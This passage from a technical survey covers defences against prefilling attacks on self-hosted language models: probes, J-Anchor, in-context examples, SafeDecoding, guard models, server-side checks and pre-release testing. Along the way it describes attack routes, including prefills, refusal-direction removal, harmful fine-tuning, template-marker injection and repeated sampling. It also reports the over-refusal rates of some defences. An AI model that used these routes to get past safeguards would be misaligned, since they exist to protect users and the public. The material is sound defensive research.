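Zhang and colleagues reported that the probe wrongly flagged only 0.4% of Gemma-2-9B's answers to XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Yang and colleagues later tested the method on newer models, alongside their own defence, J-Anchor. The success rates in the table cover three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | XSTest refusals, no defence | XSTest refusals, probe | XSTest refusals, J-Anchor | 500-token prefill success, probe | 500-token prefill success, J-Anchor |
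|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 8.4% | 7.6% | 0–0.3% | 0–2.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 12.0% | 60.4% | 16.0% | 6.9–8.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% | 1.0–5.0% | 0–1.0% |

The probe still stopped most attacks, but on the two newer models it also blocked a large share of harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues counted only the probe's alarms as false refusals, while Yang and colleagues also counted the model's own refusals, but this difference can't explain an increase of 48 percentage points on Gemma 4. The probe may suit some models better than others, or Yang and colleagues may not have found the best settings for it. They were promoting a competing method, so a test by someone with no stake in either method would help.

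Repeated checks also make it more likely that a harmless answer will be stopped by mistake. If a probe wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless readings and the errors were independent, 20 checks would stop about 10% of harmless answers. Errors within one answer are probably related, which would lower the figure, but accuracy on single readings still makes the probe look better than it would be in use.

### Restoring a lost refusal

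J-Anchor intervenes in the model's hidden states during the answer. Yang and colleagues measured a refusal signal, associated with words such as "cannot", and a harm signal, associated with words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". Both signals weaken as the model processes a prefill. By the end, the refusal signal has fallen to its level for a harmless request, but the harm signal is still detectable.

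*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a similar split, in which the model's representation of harm stays intact at the request but the refusal fails in the answer. Strengthening the harm signal early in the answer restored some refusals.

J-Anchor records both signals just before the prefill begins. If either suggests a risky request, the runtime raises the refusal signal whenever it drops below a target based on the recorded values. This needs no retraining, and the models' mathematics scores stayed close to normal.

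Comparison tests generally support the idea that the direction of the push matters. When Yang and colleagues pushed the hidden states in random directions, short prefills still succeeded on 34.5% to 49.5% of StrongREJECT requests for three of the four models. But on Gemma 4, random pushes worked as well as J-Anchor, and prefills succeeded on only 0.3% of requests. The low rate on that model could come from disrupting the answer in general, so it is weak evidence that J-Anchor restored a refusal. On Qwen3-8B, 500-token prefills still succeeded on 11.5% of requests with J-Anchor in place.

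### Examples in the prompt

A deployer can also try to teach recovery by putting examples in the prompt, without changing the model or the runtime. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this on nine models in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. Examples that began by agreeing and then switched to a refusal with "However" worked much better than examples of plain refusals, which did little.

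With six prefilled tokens, the turning examples cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 92.5% to 15.0% for Vicuna-7B and from 22.9% to 1.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to a judge model. Mistral-7B's rate fell only from 95.4% to 63.1%. The examples helped much less on SorryBench, which covers a wider range of subjects: Vicuna-7B's rate fell only from 68.2% to 62.9%. Xue and colleagues say that the defence depends on how closely the examples resemble the request, which may explain the weaker result on SorryBench.

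The "no free lunch" in the title refers to a trade-off between safety and usefulness. The same examples made most of the models refuse harmless requests more often, and larger models did no better in this respect. The model seems to learn from the examples to break off and refuse, but it doesn't learn well enough when to do so.

The defence also weakened when the researchers combined the prefill with a jailbreak prompt. On a set of 100 harmful requests, the attack success rate against the defended Vicuna-7B rose from 10% to between 72% and 78%. The examples protect a deployer only if users can't replace the part of the prompt that contains them.

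### Which tests each defence has faced

The table summarises the main published results. A dash means that the main results include no such test.

| Defence | Ready-made prefill | Tailored prefill | Refusal direction removed | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery examples | Strong when short, weaker at 500 tokens | – | Fails | Fails |
| DeepRefusal | Strong | – | Strong on two models, partial on a third | – |
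| Circuit breakers | Depends on the model | – | Depends on the model | – |
| INSEP | Strong against a general opening | – | Strong | – |
| Any-Depth Alignment, probe | Strong | – | – | Strong while the probe runs |
| J-Anchor | Strong | – | – | – |
| Examples in the prompt | Depends on the model and requests | – | – | – |
| Answer-Then-Check | – | Small loss | – | – |

Answer-Then-Check, the defence in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), trains a model to plan an answer and check its safety before it replies. When its developers combined jailbreak prompts with a prefill that imitated the start of this check, safety scores fell by an average of 3.68%. This is encouraging, but the prefill only began the check and let the model decide whether the answer was safe, whereas the *ShallowDefend* experiments overwrote the model's decision.

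Tailoring the prefilled opening to a particular model can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds, as Struppek and colleagues found when they adapted theirs to Qwen3-Next Thinking. A defence tested only against standard openings could therefore still fail against tailored ones.

Both designs have likely weak points. J-Anchor does nothing if the model shows no sign of concern before the prefill begins, so an attacker might get past it by disguising the request. Any-Depth Alignment depends on a classifier of hidden states, and Brugere and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which attackers evaded such classifiers without changing the model's behaviour. Nobody has shown that either attack works on these defences.

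### Changes to the weights

Recovery training does not stop a model's owner from disabling its safeguards. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples still broke their model's safeguards, although the attack sometimes worked less well than on the original model. In Xie and colleagues' tests, removing the refusal direction succeeded about 80% of the time against three recovery-trained models.

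Even harmless fine-tuning can undo the training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B on ordinary instructions for 50 steps, and its refusal rate with 100-token prefills fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had reported that their model lost less safety than the original during harmless fine-tuning. These findings are compatible, because a model can lose less safety than the original and still lose most of its resistance to prefills. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data should repeat its prefill tests afterwards.

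Any-Depth Alignment held up much better. After 1,000 steps of harmless fine-tuning, the probe detected over 99% of 100-token prefills on Gemma-2-9B. After harmful fine-tuning, it detected about 90% on Gemma-2-9B and nearly 100% on Llama-2-7B. This robustness could help a deployer who customises a model or hosts versions that customers have fine-tuned.

Qi and colleagues also designed a fine-tuning method that limits how much the model's predictions for the first five tokens of an answer can change. Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate to 88.9%; with the limit, the rate was 4.6%. The method suits a provider that sells fine-tuning and controls the process, but the owner of a local copy can use ordinary fine-tuning instead.

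INSEP comes closest to a defence that stays in the downloaded weights and resists abliteration. On Qwen2.5-7B, its harm score was at most 0.171 across the four weight edits, compared with up to 0.847 for the undefended model. Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat, or an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model. They say INSEP makes an attack harder, but do not claim it makes one impossible.

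Removing dangerous material from the pretraining data limits what the model knows rather than its willingness to answer. Neither a prefill nor abliteration can recover facts that the model never learned. An owner could still supply the missing material through fine-tuning or in the prompt, but would first have to find it. The approach makes most sense for narrow, specialised subjects such as methods for making biological weapons. It can do little about fraud or harassment, which need only general knowledge and fluent writing. It may also take useful knowledge away from legitimate researchers.

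## What can a deployer do at the server?

A deployer can put a program between end users and the runtime so that users can't prefill answers, replace the system prompt or change the sampling settings. The program accepts only the user's text, builds the rest of the request itself and checks the answer before passing it on. Users can still try to persuade the model in their own words, so the deployer also needs filters and limits on the model's tools.

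### Network limits and logins

The deployer first has to control who can reach the runtime. Ollama's instructions for publishing a server through a proxy include a sample configuration that forwards every request without requiring a login, so a deployer who copies it has to add one.

Even a server that accepts only local connections, the default for Ollama and llama.cpp, may be exposed to websites, because a page open in a browser on the same machine can send it requests. The server's cross-origin settings determine whether the page can read the replies. According to Debian, llama.cpp allows every website by default. Ollama allows only pages served from the machine itself.

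A key helps only if it covers every route to the model. vLLM's *Security* lists the endpoints (addresses that accept requests) that vLLM's key does not protect. One, built for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker, runs the model just as the protected endpoints do. Others can pause the server or update the model's weights. vLLM's developers recommend a reverse proxy, a server that stands in front of the runtime and forwards only requests to approved endpoints. The proxy can also add a login, rate limits and logs.

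Red Hat, which sells a supported version of vLLM, describes an API key as basic protection in *Configuring API key authentication* and recommends encrypting connections too. The key should stay on the deployer's server, because users can copy any key their browser sends.

These measures keep strangers out. A logged-in user can still use everything that the approved endpoints accept.

### Completion endpoints and templates

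The proxy should block completion endpoints, which skip the chat template. In Ollama, raw mode is a field in an ordinary text-generation request, so blocking addresses is not enough and the deployer's program has to remove that field.

The table shows what each runtime allows by default if requests reach it unfiltered.

| | Ollama | vLLM | llama.cpp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | None | Optional key, covers only some endpoints | Optional key |
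| Prefill in a chat request | Yes, according to Do | If the request asks for it | Yes |
| Text without a template | Yes, in raw mode | Yes, at the completion endpoint | Yes, at the completion endpoint |
| Sampling settings in the request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

vLLM is stricter about templates than its list of request fields suggests. The list includes a field for a replacement template, but according to Red Hat, the server ignores the replacement unless the deployer has chosen to trust templates from requests. Another field passes values to the existing template, which on some models can switch off the reasoning stage. Ollama has a request field for the same purpose. A deployer should fix this setting, because gpt-oss-120b became far easier to attack when researchers skipped its reasoning.

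### Building the message list on the server

The most useful measure is to store the conversation on the server. The user's browser sends only the new text and a conversation number. The server checks that the conversation belongs to the logged-in user, then assembles the system prompt, the stored messages and the new text. This prevents the user from replacing the system prompt, inventing an earlier answer, faking a tool result or adding a prefill.

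Some applications keep the history in the browser to avoid storing it. The server can then attach a code

C = MAC(K, u, H),

where K is a secret key, u identifies the user and conversation, H is the history and MAC is a standard function for detecting changes. When the history comes back, the server recomputes the code and rejects the request if the two differ. The user can still send back an older, genuine version of the conversation, for example from just before a refusal, and try again.

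Users' messages still carry some risk. If the runtime treats template markers typed by a user as real ones, the user may be able to end their own turn and begin the assistant's. The deployer should test for this with the chosen model and runtime, and remove the markers from users' text if necessary. Jailbreak prompts also remain a risk because they are ordinary user text.

### Refusing requests that end with an assistant message

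A server can reject any request whose last message has the assistant role, as Do recommends. In his tests on Amazon's Bedrock service, which enforces this rule, all 420 prefill attempts on Llama-3.1-8B failed because the requests never reached the model. Simple prefills usually worked on the same model when Dotsinski and Eustratiadis ran it themselves.

Do's claim that self-hosted runtimes do not check message order comes from a security vendor, and the runtimes' documentation only partly supports it. In vLLM, the field that makes the model continue the final message is off by default, so a list that ends with an assistant message gets a fresh answer unless the request turns that field on. This default prevents accidental prefilling, but an attacker can turn the field on.

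The default also matters for testing, because a test that leaves the field off does not test a prefill. Do never specifies which runtime served the self-hosted models or how the tests set this field. If some tests left it off, that would help explain the low success rates on those models.

llama.cpp, which Do does not mention, is more permissive. According to *server, webui*, a request can trigger prefilling there even when the deployer has switched it off. The check therefore belongs in the deployer's own program, which should reject the final assistant message and remove any field that asks the model to continue it.

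A server that builds the message list itself should never produce a request with a prefilled answer. A check that rejects such requests is still worth having, because another developer may later add a feature that forwards messages directly. The check breaks "Continue" buttons and programs that use prefills to control format, so Do's claim that it has no effect on normal use is true of a simple chat page but not of these uses.

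### Fixing the sampling settings

Most applications can set the sampling settings on the server and ignore any that users send. An application that needs some variety can let users choose a temperature from a narrow range, provided the deployer has tested both ends of it.

The program should list the fields it accepts and drop all others. A list of forbidden fields would soon be out of date, because servers add new ones, such as llama.cpp's prefill field. It would also have to be long, because vLLM has fields that ban words, restrict the answer to chosen tokens or impose a format. Another vLLM option returns the full text given to the model, including the deployer's system prompt, so a user may not need an attack to obtain it.

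One vLLM field sets how many separate answers a single request produces. vLLM allows up to 16,384 by default but suggests a limit such as 64 or 128 for public servers, because large values can exhaust the server's memory. The limit also restricts repeated sampling. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, a request for 16,384 answers would have about an 81% chance of including at least one, if the server could complete it. With 64 answers, the chance is about 0.6%. A chat page needs only one answer, so the deployer can set the number to 1.

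The deployer should also limit the length of answers, since llama.cpp sets no limit by default. Users can still repeat a request at the permitted settings. Rate limits slow them down, and the deployer can log refusals for each account to see who keeps trying.

### Changing the probabilities to favour refusals

A deployer can also make refusals more likely by controlling how the next token is chosen. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a copy of a model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests. They then ran this safer copy alongside the original for the first two tokens of each answer.

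At each of these steps, the method considers only tokens that rank high in both models, and extends the two rankings until they share at least five. If P(v) is the original model's probability for token v and E(v) the expert's, the new score is

S(v) = P(v) + α(E(v) − P(v)),

which the runtime rescales into probabilities. The researchers set α to 3, so the method exaggerates any difference between the models. In a simplified example with two tokens, suppose the original gives a compliant opening 80% and a refusal 20%, while the expert gives them 60% and 40%. The compliant opening's score is 0.8 + 3 × (0.6 − 0.8) = 0.2 and the refusal's is 0.8, so refusal becomes the likelier choice.

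The researchers tested six attacks that change only the request. On Vicuna-7B, success rates fell from 40–100% to 0–9%, where any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. Generation took only 7% longer, and the conversation quality score barely changed.

None of the attacks used a prefill, and the method would probably do little against one. It would adjust the two tokens after the inserted text, but the expert has learned to refuse only from the first word of a response. Xie and colleagues found that this kind of training left Llama-3-8B vulnerable to prefills. The method's developers also report that the model first refused and then complied in 31 of 250 responses (12%). They call such cases rare, but that is a substantial failure rate for a method that controls only the opening.

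### Guard models on the way in and out

In its 2025 model card for gpt-oss, OpenAI warns that developers and companies may need to add safeguards to match those around its hosted models. It also advises them to filter or summarise the model's raw reasoning before showing it to users.

An input guard classifies the request before the main model sees it. This can work well against a simple prefill attack, which often states the harmful request plainly and relies on the prefill to prevent a refusal. The guard should read the whole conversation, because a user can spread a request over several messages.

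An output guard classifies what the model writes, so it can catch harmful text whatever attack produced it. It has to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, since models in the FAR.AI study often wrote harmful text in their reasoning and then refused. Ollama returns the reasoning in a separate field, and llama.cpp can too, so a filter that checks only the answer field would miss it. The deployer can also withhold the reasoning from users.

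Both guards should run on the server, with no request field that turns them off. If the application shows text as the model generates it, users may see harmful passages before the output guard has finished. The server can hold back each block of text until the guard has checked it, which adds a short delay.

Published accuracy figures poorly predict how a guard model will perform in a new application. The results from the two guard models in the FAR.AI study differed widely on the same answers, so a deployer's choice of guard could matter a great deal.

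False alarm rates vary just as much. The hidden-state probe from Any-Depth Alignment, which does a similar job inside the runtime, rarely blocked harmless requests on one Gemma model but blocked many on a newer one.

An older method, which asks the model to examine its own answer, was equally uneven in tests by Xu and colleagues. On Vicuna-7B, it cut the success rates of five attacks to between 4% and 16% but left a sixth at 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it lowered the conversation quality score from 6.38 to 1.31 out of 10, apparently because the model often misjudged harmless answers.

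Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many mistakes when harmful requests are rare. If a share π of requests is harmful, the guard detects a share D of those and wrongly flags a share F of the rest, then the share of its alarms that are correct is

πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, and the guard catches 95% of harmful requests but also blocks 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones and blocks 999 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its alarms are correct. A deployer should therefore measure false alarms on their own users' requests and have a person review some alarms before closing accounts.

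Attackers can also disguise text so that a guard model classifies it as harmless.

### Limiting the tools

Each tool should have only the permissions of the user who makes the request, as in the example of the energy supplier.

General-purpose tools need more care, because a model that can run commands may reach everything on the machine. llama.cpp's built-in tools can edit files and run shell commands. They are off by default, and the manual advises against enabling them in untrusted environments.

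Corona (2026), a security report on llama.cpp's web chat page, warns that an attacker could use these tools to run commands or steal data. The page asks the user to approve each tool call unless the user has chosen not to be asked. The report recommends leaving the tools off, requiring approval for every call, disabling the page or isolating the tools from the rest of the system. An API key does not protect a user who has already entered it in the page.

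A container separates a program from the rest of the machine, but it gives only partial protection. For example, vLLM's optional code interpreter runs in a container that may be able to reach the deployer's internal network by default, so the deployer has to block that access separately.

### Format control without a prefill

Users who want output in a fixed format can use JSON schemas instead of prefills. The deployer can keep a short list of schemas on the server and let users choose one by name, without letting them supply their own. Each schema should give the model a way to decline, such as a status field and a field for the reason.

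If every answer must open with the same words, the application can add them after the model has finished. The server can resume an interrupted answer by prefilling from its own stored copy. In both cases, the user supplies no text for the assistant turn.

### Testing before release

A deployer should test the application and the model separately. To test the application, testers send requests that an ordinary user should not be able to make, such as requests with a second system message, an assistant message at the end or an unapproved sampling setting. The server should reject each request or remove the forbidden part. Testers should repeat these checks after every runtime update, since an update can add a new way to prefill answers.

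The model also needs a prefill test, even if the application blocks prefills. Do points out that a configuration change or a move to another provider can make prefilling possible again. The deployer can also use the results to see how much safety depends on the server's checks. Here is one possible plan for 100 harmful requests.

| Test | Settings | Answers per request | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
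| No prefill | Default | 100 | 10,000 |
| No prefill | Lowest and highest permitted temperature | 20 at each | 4,000 |
| Five kinds of prefill, five wordings each | Default | 1 per wording | 2,500 |
| The same prefills | Highest permitted temperature | 1 per wording | 2,500 |

Testers should use a general prefill and one that names the subject, because the general one alone would miss many failures. In Do's tests, GPT-4o resisted all the basic openings but failed when the attack presented the request as a formatting task. For a reasoning model, testers should also place prefills in the reasoning stage and try skipping that stage. vLLM has an option to return the complete input text, which testers can use to confirm that each prefill reached the model as intended.

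The deployer should run the same tests with the guards on and off, and include harmless requests to measure false refusals. They should report which judge scored the answers, the number of tries per request, and the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer. A person should also read a sample of the answers.

### A deployer who wants harmful output

None of these measures stops a deployer who wants harmful output, because the checks, guards and logs all run on the deployer's own machine. The deployer can leave them out or send requests directly to the runtime.
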